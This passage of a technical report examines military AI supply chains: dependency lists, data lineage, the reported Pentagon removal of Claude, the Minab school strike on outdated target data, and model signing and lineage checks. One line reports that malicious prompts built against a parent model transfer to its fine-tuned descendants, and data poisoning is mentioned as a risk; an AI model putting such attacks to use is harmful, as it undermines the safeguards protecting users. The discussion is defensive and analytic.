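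Suppose the tracker and the import tool both contain the same free library, which converts latitude and longitude into military grid references. The tracker's programmers copied the library's source code into their own, so no tool recognised it as a separate component. The company that made the import tool no longer exists, and the integrator wrote the import tool's component list from the manual. CISA's guidance covers the tracker's case by treating copied code as a dependency, which the list's author can record as if it were a local version of the original project.

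Once the library is added, it is the only member of the intersection. Five of the twelve parts rely on it, as many as rely on the camera. Suppose an error in the library moves every grid reference 60 metres east. The recorded positions of the lorry and the depot both shift, so they remain, say, 20 metres apart and still match. But the grid reference in the nomination is 60 metres from the real building. Comparing the two positions would never expose the error, because both went through the same code.

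A shared part can make two components fail together much more often, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the tracker and the database each give a wrong position once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong together once in 10,000 cases. If half of each one's errors come from the shared library, they will be wrong together at least once in 200 cases, or at least 50 times as often.

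The number of dependents is only a guide to where to look. A library that formats dates on screens may have more dependents than the detector's weights but do far less harm when it fails. Engineers should note beside each arrow what passes along it and what would happen if that were wrong. They should also mark where a part has a working substitute, which a plain arrow doesn't show.

### What the lists leave out

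The summary service sends the track and the database entry to a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. The integrator can list the model's name but cannot compute a hash without the model file, so under the G7 elements it should mark the hash as unknown. The supplier could also change the model without changing its name. A contract can require notice of every change, or it can require a fixed version on the government's own network, where the buyer's engineers can check the file.

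A bill of materials lists what a component needs but not who uses its output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls these unlisted users undeclared consumers. For example, one team may log a model's predictions, and another may start using them without telling the first. Later changes to the model then alter the second team's system without warning. The paper also describes hidden feedback loops, in which a model's output influences its own future input.

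In the invented chain, an undeclared consumer could be a maintenance script that reads the tracker's log every night. Whenever a track has ended within 50 metres of a database entry, the script marks that entry as recently confirmed. When the lorry stops beside the depot, the script refreshes the six-year-old entry, and the next analyst sees yesterday's date even though nobody has looked at the building. The chain now produces the evidence for its own matches and hides the entry's age, the one detail that might have made an analyst hesitate.

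A component list can omit companies as well as code. CISA asks list authors to name only one producer for each component, which helps to separate products with the same name but leaves out subcontractors. The firm that wrote the tracker for a larger supplier might not appear anywhere. The G7 elements are better, at least for models, because they allow several producers and cover data labelling. The accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described still applies, since a main contractor may know its own subcontractors but not theirs. A buyer can require every supplier to name the company that did the work as well as the one that sold it, and to pass the duty to keep lists down to its own suppliers.

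### Searching for undeclared parts

Binary analysis searches a finished program for unlisted components, and CISA suggests using it to check whether a list is complete. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions, but traces of the original survive, such as error messages, tables of numbers and distinctive sequences of instructions. An analysis tool compares these with a catalogue of known libraries. The coordinate library would probably contain the number 6,378,137, the Earth's equatorial radius in metres under the standard GPS uses. If that number appeared in both the tracker and the import tool, it would show only that both do calculations about the Earth's shape. Long sequences of identical instructions would be good evidence that the two programs share code.

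The method does not work on hosted services, because the buyer has no file to examine. It can also miss code that a supplier has encrypted or heavily modified, and it cannot show whether the program ever uses the code it contains. Some licences forbid this kind of analysis, so the buyer should get permission before signing.

A traffic inventory shows which machines exchange data. Network equipment can log the source, destination, time and size of every connection without storing the contents. An engineer compares a month or more of these logs with the arrows in the graph, then asks the owners of each unexplained connection what it is for. This would reveal the nightly maintenance script only if it ran on a different machine from the tracker. It would also miss data that someone carries between classified networks on a disk, and a yearly job that ran outside the logging period.

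If every application reaches its language models through one shared gateway, the network logs show only connections to the gateway, and an engineer cannot tell which application uses which model. The gateway's own logs can show this if each application has separate credentials. Sculley and colleagues also recommended access restrictions as a defence against undeclared consumers. A team that has to request a key to read the tracker's log identifies itself as a consumer, and if the key expires after a few months, whether the team renews it shows whether it still needs the data. Neither measure works if several teams share a key or if one team copies the data for the others.

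Engineers can also plant a recognisable false value in a test copy of the system and see where it turns up. An imaginary depot with a unique name might appear in the analyst's summary, as expected, and also in a logistics report that no one had connected with the target database. The test would miss a component that only counts or averages entries, because the name wouldn't appear in its output. The test copy has to be strictly separate from live systems, since an imaginary target in a real database could get someone killed.

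The most direct test is to switch a part off. The engineer uses the graph to predict what will fail, stops the part for a set period, and compares the results with the prediction. Any failure that wasn't predicted points to an arrow missing from the graph. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes how Google did this with Chubby, an internal service that helps its other programs coordinate. Chubby failed so rarely that teams built systems which assumed it never would, so its operators began to take it down deliberately in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised.

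A military cannot switch off its target database in the middle of an operation, so such tests have to happen during exercises or on a full copy of the system. However, a copy contains only the consumers that somebody knew to copy. The tests can also miss parts that fail quietly. If the language model is unavailable, the summary service might reuse an earlier summary or fill in a template, and the screen would look normal. Testers therefore have to read the output as well as check that there is some. A two-hour test will also miss a job that runs once a month.

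Comparing the results of two searches can give a rough estimate of how many undeclared dependencies remain hidden. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the traffic logs reveal 20 undeclared dependencies and a switch-off test reveals 15, of which 12 were also in the logs. The test therefore found 60% of the dependencies in the logs. If it finds all undeclared dependencies at that rate, its 15 are 60% of a total of about 25. The two searches found 23 between them, so about two are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two methods miss dependencies independently, and a rare or quiet dependency is likely to be missed by both.

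### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

In 2026 the Pentagon set itself a large test of this kind by deciding to remove Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept use for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, according to AFP's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026).

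Officials expected the removal to be difficult. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior administration official said that rival models "are just behind" in specialised government applications, which would complicate an abrupt switch. The Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on unclassified systems, but not yet for its more sensitive classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes Pentagon leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and seeing the risk of losing access. A dependency graph with substitutes marked on it could have shown them this before any dispute, since many classified uses would have appeared as dependent on a single supplier with no alternative.

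President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon, among others, six months to phase it out, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic received the department's letter on 4 March. By 20 March the Marine Corps had said it would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*.

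Because of the supply-chain label, contractors also had to search for uses of Claude. They had to stop using it in their work for the US military, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they could keep it for unrelated projects, according to the German broadcaster DW. A bill of materials could help a contractor find a product that calls Claude, but not one whose code its engineers had written with Claude, because it lists what a program contains and needs, not the tools used to write it. To find such use, a contractor would have to check its own accounts, invoices and working practices.

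Estimates of the effort varied widely. The order implied that six months would be enough. Circlo, a website that gives little sourcing, reported estimates of 12 to 18 months, with heavy costs for recertification and lost productivity. According to Scientific American, the work might be slow because staff had to remove each integration piece by piece, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. One interviewee told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

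*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. An unlisted model in Maven therefore has more users than it would have had in any one of those systems, but engineers have fewer places to search for it.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the blacklisting. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against it but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin sits in California and the appeals court in Washington, so the second ruling came in a parallel challenge, not an appeal against the first. Neither ruling required the Pentagon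 to keep Claude, and the removal continued.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in mid-September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The department missed its original target of the end of August because Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, where it helped to sort and analyse information.

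The reported halt came a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, which was longer than the order allowed but much shorter than Circlo's range. The delay is weak evidence that the Pentagon didn't know where Claude was. Security approvals could account for much of it, and Circlo reported that some agencies were stalling in the hope of a settlement. Stopping use also requires less than removing every integration, so some of the work in the longer estimates may remain. A better measure would be how many uses of Claude the Pentagon found after finishing its first inventory, but it has not published that number.

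Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies Maven, so it has an interest in that answer, and outsiders cannot check it. Scientific American pointed out that every AI model fails in its own way, so a replacement that is just as accurate overall can still mislead analysts who are used to how the old one behaves. In the invented chain, the old model might usually have mentioned the review date of an old database entry, while the new one usually leaves it out. Both write fluent summaries and nothing breaks, but the analyst is no longer prompted to check the depot. To detect a change like that, the Pentagon would have to run both models on the same stored inputs and compare the summaries, which is possible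 only if its trace records include those inputs.

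## Tracing data from sensor and database to decision

Data lineage links a nomination to the database entry the software matched and to the evidence behind that entry. A bill of materials can show only that the nomination passed through a target database.

### Building lineage one link at a time

The work starts with identifiers. In the invented example, each frame, each box, the track, the depot entry, the summary and the nomination all need one. An identifier should point to a single version, such as "entry 338, version 4", so that a later correction doesn't change what old links lead to. Nobody should reuse an identifier. A hash works well for files.

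Places are harder to number than files, because they split and merge. A fence can turn one barracks into a smaller barracks and a housing block. If both keep the barracks' old number, even correct information about the housing can't be recorded separately.

Each part of the chain then writes a trace record for every transformation it makes. Software stores the links in a table with two columns, one for the derived item and one for the item it came from. The lorry's track came from three boxes, so it takes up three rows. An ordinary database can store and search this table. Recording every link is harder, because the table also needs rows from a language model on a supplier's computers and from an analyst who copies coordinates by hand.

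### One nomination in the W3C's model

A system built with parts from a dozen suppliers needs a common vocabulary for these records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three main types. An entity is a thing, such as an image, a database entry or a summary. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

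The table describes the lorry's nomination in these terms. Its first row gives the origin of the depot entry, which dates from years before the drone took off.

| Activity (invented example) | Entities it used | Entities it generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the database entry | One satellite image | Depot entry, version 4 | Intelligence analyst |
| Frame selection | 90 frames of video | Six frames | Selection software |
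| Detection | Six frames, detector weights | Six scored boxes, three of them rejected | Detector program |
| Tracking | Three boxes | One track | Tracker |
| Matching | The track, depot entry version 4 | One match | Matching software |
| Summarising | The match, the depot entry | A few lines of text | Hosted language model |
| Nominating | The text | The target nomination | Analyst |

In PROV's text notation, slightly simplified, the matching step looks like this:

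```
used(matching, track-7)
used(matching, depot-entry-v4)
wasGeneratedBy(match-7, matching)
wasDerivedFrom(match-7, depot-entry-v4)
wasAssociatedWith(matching, matching-software, limit-50m)
```

The last item in the last line is a plan, PROV's term for the instructions an agent followed. This plan records the 50-metre limit. The pass mark and the rule of three should likewise be recorded as plans in their own steps.

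Because PROV accepts software as an agent, a supplier could name only the language model as the agent for the summary. The *actedOnBehalfOf* relation links a program to the person or organisation responsible for it. A buyer should require that link for every program in the chain.

A PROV file can also be valid while leaving out most of what happened. The standard has rules against contradictions, such as an activity using an entity before that entity exists, but it does not require a supplier to record the standing instructions that shaped the summary.

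### Searching backwards and forwards

To find out what the nomination was based on, an investigator follows its links back to their sources, using the same procedure that finds a component's dependencies in the graph. The search should end at original observations, which for the lorry are the drone's video and one satellite image. If it ended at the depot entry because that entry had no recorded source, nobody could show why the database lists a depot there.

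This search would not find the three rejected boxes, because the nomination does not derive from them. To find them, the investigator has to trace the three accepted boxes back to the detection activity, then look up everything else that activity generated. This is impossible if the system stores only the two-column table, which is a good reason to record activities as well as links.

A forward search follows the same links in the opposite direction. Suppose a patrol finds that the depot is now a clinic. Starting from version 4 of the entry, a maintainer might find the lorry nomination, two older nominations, a route-planning map, and 40 training images that software had labelled "depot". The maintainer then issues version 5. PROV can record it as a revision of version 4, along with when version 4 ceased to be valid, so any later use of the old version is easy to detect.

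The earlier uses matter more because the entry became wrong when the building changed, perhaps years before the patrol, and every nomination since then needs review. The search will also miss copies that left the system, such as a briefing slide or a printed list.

### Labels on military data, and the 2025 guidance

Armed forces already attach labels to data, and some of these labels preserve its lineage for part of the path from sensor to decision. Drone video that follows NATO's motion imagery standard, STANAG 4609, can include metadata with the time, the aircraft's position and the coordinates at the centre of the picture. Two other NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, define a confidentiality label and a way of binding it to a file. Such labels are easy to lose when data passes from one step to the next. For example, an object detector outputs a set of boxes, so the frame's time and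 position are kept only if the program copies them into the output.

US classification rules keep labels attached as information moves from one document to another. An official who writes a new document from classified sources must carry over the most restrictive marking among them and identify the sources, a form of lineage that long predates AI. A similar rule for dates would label a new document with the age of its oldest essential evidence.

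In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises organisations to track the provenance of the data they use to train and run AI, use hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and sign authorised revisions. It concentrates on risks from the data supply chain, deliberate data poisoning, and drift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use stops resembling its training data.

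Checking hashes and signatures would not catch the error in the depot entry, because nobody altered the entry when the building changed.

### Four dates that systems merge

An entry about a place has at least four dates: when someone or something observed the place, when a person entered the record, when a person last reviewed it, and when someone used it. The table gives these dates for the invented depot before and after a routine review.

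| Date | Depot entry | The same entry after a routine review |
|---|---|---|
| World observed | Seven years ago | Seven years ago |
| Record entered | Six and a half years ago | Six and a half years ago |
| Last reviewed | Six years ago | Last month |
| Used | Today | Today |

The reviewer in the third column acted honestly. They compared the entry's label with the attached satellite image, found that the two agreed, and confirmed the entry. The image was still the seven-year-old one, but if the analyst's screen has room for only one date and shows that of the most recent review, the entry looks a month old.

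Software can work out the age of a conclusion with two rules. When several observations each support the same fact, the fact takes the date of the newest one. When a conclusion needs several facts to be true, it takes the oldest of their dates. The lorry nomination needs a lorry to be there, which the drone observed today, and the building to be a depot, which a satellite observed seven years ago. The nomination is therefore seven years old.

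A new image should update the date on a recorded fact only if someone used the image to check that fact. Someone planning a flight path may look at last week's image of a building labeled "depot" without checking what the building is used for. In that case, the date on the "depot" label should not change.

Copied sources can mislead in the same way. Suppose the depot entry cites an imagery report and a later regional survey, both of which call the building a depot. A backward search shows that the survey copied the label from the imagery report, so both rest on one image. Suppose also that the analyst began with even odds and that each report is right four times in five. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Two independent reports would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Because the survey adds no new observation of the building, the odds are still 4 to 1, but an analyst who counted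 both reports would put the chance of error at 6% instead of 20%.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances had opened, and the grounds had gained play areas and a painted sports field. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area to 2017 at the latest. The school also had a lively website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian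 girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was hit twice and that its building was "the intended point of impact". That rules out a stray missile, but a planner could still have believed the building was military.

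The US government has been less clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). President Trump later said "I don't think it was us" (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 17 September (Keaten, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

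Counts of the dead differ by source. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media gave 168. Associated Press reported both figures, along with hospital doctors' estimate that day of at least 108 bodies, which the doctors thought too low. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev. The UN mission counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which also implies 156 at the school. Figures from the first weeks were less reliable. Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, according to The New York Times. Ali and Stewart's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador in Geneva put the number of students killed at 150, well above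 both later counts of children.

News coverage of the UN findings also had a small lineage failure, in which a correction did not reach one copy of a story. An early Reuters version reported that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Reuters later replaced the reference to the commander with one to the nearby naval complex, according to the correction at the top of Le Poidevin (2026), *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. AsiaOne's copy, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), kept the original claim.

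### What unnamed officials said about the cause

Almost all public information about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March, people familiar with the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that "target coding" from the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school building as a military target, and that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from that outdated data. Ali and Stewart reported the same day that two sources had also described outdated intelligence. Readers cannot tell whether the two news organisations had separate sources, so the second report is weaker confirmation than it seems.

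The Los Angeles Times published the fullest account of the missing connection, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets never learned of it.

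The central database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. When asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson referred only in general terms to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

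The planners' images were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the building had already had its own entrances for at least three years. The age of the images therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a careful reader might have recognised a school in them, as the analyst who wrote the note apparently did. The label "military" was probably older than the images, and nobody had used them to reassess it. A rule that rejected images over ten years old would have let this target through.

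*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* assumes that the whole compound had a single number in the Basic Encyclopedia, the US catalogue of installations. If so, the school had no record of its own where anyone could have entered the note as a correction. This is a guess, though it fits the problem of sites that split into separate places.

*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* (Reader Supported News) cites a former senior defence official who said that a target, once in the database, may get no further review until someone considers striking it. People would normally have checked the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before the Minab strike, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new images, but without that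 comparison they had little reason to doubt the label. US doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

A more damaging claim is that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. CNN reported this in July, according to PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). PressTV is Iranian state media and has a motive to promote the story, but The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* also covered it. If the claim is true, part of the system correctly warned that the intelligence was outdated, and commanders overrode it.

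### How far Maven contributed

Officials told The New York Times that the mistake was a human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti reaches the same view from interviews with former officers. The officers expected the base to have been on a target list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

Other accounts give software a larger part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) calls AI's role unclear but cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence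 and compressed timelines.

These accounts can all be true. People probably created the wrong label years before Maven existed in its present form, and Maven may then have retrieved the target, ranked it and displayed it beside newer ones. Just Security describes this possibility as laundering, in which passing through an AI system makes an old error look like sound analysis. Officials who say that AI didn't cause the error are talking about where the label came from. They have not said publicly what Maven showed the officers who approved the target, or whether it showed how old the evidence was.

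Trace records from Maven would settle the matter, but an earlier episode gives reason to doubt that they exist. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

### The changes to Maven and their limit

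Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information about civilian activity around targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

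Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the authoritative databases. This limit makes sense because software that can overwrite entries could spread its own mistakes to everyone who uses the databases. But it means Maven can flag a building as a probable school while the database still lists it as a naval facility. A planner who reads the database through another tool sees the old label and no flag.

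The database could carry a "disputed" mark instead. Maven or any analyst could set the mark, everyone who opened the entry would see it, and only the agency that owns the entry could clear it. Each mark would need a deadline and a named person to resolve it, or disputes would go unread as the 2019 note did. The extra public information needs lineage too, because online maps often copy from one another and three that agree may rest on a single observation.

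### Whether better lineage would have prevented the strike

On the reported facts, lineage alone would not have saved the school. A backward search from the target would have found a label, some images, several reviews and a set of coordinates, all properly connected. It would have missed the analyst's note because nothing linked the note to the target, and tracing exposes a missing link only if something checks for it.

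The missing check was a search by location, in which software takes the coordinates of each proposed target and looks for entries on the same spot in every other database and map. If any entry lists the building as something else, the target goes on hold. The records don't need to be linked already, but the search requires a list of all the databases and access to them across classification levels.

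Cross-checking also needs at least one database that is right. The Pentagon's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites should serve this purpose. But Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that cuts to the office stopped its work on updating it. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building from outdated maps. CIA director George Tenet later testified that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, so cross-checking them would not have revealed the error.

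An age rule would be simpler, but it could easily flag too many targets. The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 targets for the first day of a war fail a five-year limit, and one of the 600 is a school. Reviewers who see a warning on most targets will soon learn to dismiss it, and could miss the school. The rule works better if it starts with fixed buildings close to homes or public roads, and if targets drop off the list by default when nobody has refreshed their data. A warning that a commander can click past is much weaker than removal by default, as CNN's report suggests.

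Data lineage combined with a location check and an automatic hold might well have stopped this strike, though lineage alone probably would not have. The building was a fixed site that had been on file for years and was visible in commercial images, and public information identified it as a school.

A record of whether a warning about this target reached the commanders would be strong evidence of what they knew, which could decide the legal case. In March, Just Security thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely if an outdated database had caused the strike and nobody had specifically warned the commanders. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the US had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

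## Establishing which model produced an output

The provenance record for the lorry's nomination lists a "hosted language model" as the agent that wrote the summary, which is of little use to an investigator. A product name and version number would not be much more useful, because one name can cover several sets of weights and settings.

### What a model's name leaves out

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil, its main portal for AI tools. Work began in February to let staff use it with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Test results for the public ChatGPT may not hold for this version. An article by Vincent calls the Pentagon's new models "military-tuned", which could mean new weights, instructions or filters.

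In the invented example, fine-tuning the detector (training it further on a narrower set of examples) might change its weights slightly and lower the score of the lorry's second sighting from 0.81 to 0.79. Only two boxes would then clear the pass mark of 0.80, and the tracker would never start a track.

The language model has more settings that can change its answer. A system prompt that limits answers to two lines could cause the model to omit the depot entry's review date. Retrieval software looks up documents and adds them to the request, so the answer may change when the documents do. A filter can block or rewrite an answer after the model has produced it.

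Routing software may also choose between several models or modes offered under one name. Grok for Government, which was added to GenAI.mil, has "auto, fast and expert" modes, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. If "auto" means that software picks the mode, an investigator can't tell from the name "Grok" which mode produced an output.

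### A complete identity for the detector and the language model

A complete model identity is a list of every hash and setting that could change the output. The table gives one for each of the two models in the invented chain, with the hashes shortened.

| Item (invented example) | Detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 4c1e… | Unknown; the vendor reports "release 8" |
| Parent model | Open model, hash 77ab… | Unknown |
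| Program that runs the model | Hash b209… | Unknown |
| System prompts | None | Integrator's, hash e5d0…; unit's, hash 18fa…; developer's unknown |
| Retrieved sources | None | Depot entry, version 4 |
| Preparation of the input | Shrink each frame to 640 by 640 pixels | Request template, hash 93c7… |
| Filters and thresholds | Pass mark of 0.80 | Vendor's filter, version unknown |
| Routing | Always this model | "Auto"; model chosen unknown |
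| Randomness | None | Temperature 0.7 |

Temperature controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most likely one. At temperatures above zero, the same model can answer the same request differently each time, so one summary might mention the review date while the next leaves it out. The trace record therefore has to keep the text of the summary as well as the model's identity.

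Software can write the lines of each list in a fixed order and compute a hash of the result. Each trace record then stores only the hash, and the system keeps one copy of the full list. If two nominations have different hashes, a maintainer compares the two lists to find the line that changed.

Unknown items weaken this method. If the vendor replaced the language model's weights without renaming the release, the line would still read "unknown" and the combined value would stay the same. Anyone relying on the value needs to know how many unknown items it includes. The detector's list has none and the language model's has six.

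### Signing a model and checking it at loading

A hash in a list shows which file ran, but an operator also needs to know that the file came from the right people. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, set out a standard format for this in 2025. The signer lists every file in a bundle with its hash, then signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A bundle can include weights, configuration files and datasets, so a supplier could include the pass mark of 0.80, and nobody could change the mark later without breaking the signature.

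The signer can use a bare key, an organisation's own certificates or the free signing service Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system, and the signature records that identity, so the signer has no long-lived key to guard. OpenSSF's format also works with a private copy of Sigstore, which suits a classified network better than a public service.

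Several organisations may need to sign the model in turn. In the invented example, a laboratory publishes an open model, a supplier fine-tunes it on military images, and an engineer compresses the result to fit on the drone. Fine-tuning and compression each change the weights, so the previous signature is not valid for the new file. Whoever makes the change should sign the new version and record the hash of the old one. The drone should accept only bundles signed by the office that approved the final version for use.

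When the drone loads the detector, its software should recompute the hash of every file, compare the results with the list, check the signature on the list, and confirm that the expected organisation signed it. The last check matters because anyone can produce a valid signature with their own key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool in which the user specifies the expected identity and its provider. IBM gives users of its Granite models the exact address that should have signed them. Its instructions also set the tool to ignore some version-control files. That is reasonable here, but a reviewer should read any such list of exceptions, since the signature doesn't protect files the tool skips.

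A valid signature doesn't show what data the model was trained on, whether the model works, or whether it is still the approved version. An old release with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the drone also needs a current list of approved releases. Maruseac and colleagues describe fields for training data and hardware as future work, and even a signed statement about training data would only show who made it. A check at loading also doesn't cover changes that other software makes when it compiles the model for a chip.

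### Finding a model's ancestors

A supplier that fine-tunes an open model may never have seen the data that trained it. If the supplier's customers see only the finished detector, nobody on the programme can say what data the original model was trained on, and they may not know which model it was.

Published documentation is often little help. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a model's parent is optional, and nobody checks the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models document no parent. That figure includes hobby projects as well as major releases, so it may not reflect how defence suppliers document their models.

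A model can inherit weaknesses from the parent model it was fine-tuned from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts developed on a parent work better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models do. It argues that a buyer has reason to check whether the delivered model and any later updates came from the specified parent.

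Researchers can now do part of this check from the weights alone. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the fact that most modern networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Multiplying the weight matrices in a block gives a square matrix *M* with *d* rows. Training pushes *M* towards a multiple of the identity matrix *I* in every such network, related or not, so they subtract that part:

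*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The remainder, *R*, is particular to one model and its descendants. Comparing the remainders of two models block by block and averaging the results gives a score near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. Someone might try to disguise a copied model by reordering the units inside each block, which changes the file but not the model's behaviour. This doesn't affect the score, because *M* stays the same.

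The method perfectly separated 21 related from 24 unrelated pairs of small language models, including relatives that had been fine-tuned, pruned or compressed. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and seven that only shared its design. However, the score doesn't show which of two relatives came first, and it works only if both have the same number of layers and the same width. A match has to score higher than every model in a comparison group of *n* unrelated models, so the chance of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With seven unrelated models, that limit is still one in eight. Lowering it to one in a hundred would take 99 independently trained models of the same shape, which may not exist.

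Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is more practical because it samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. In their test, 13 models had a parent among the eight candidates. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 and made no false matches. A compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model. A test like this could show that the drone's compressed detector came from the approved original even though the hashes differ, but researchers would first have to show that it works on detectors and not only on language models.

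Neither method detects distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. The new model has fresh weights, so it looks unrelated to the old one.

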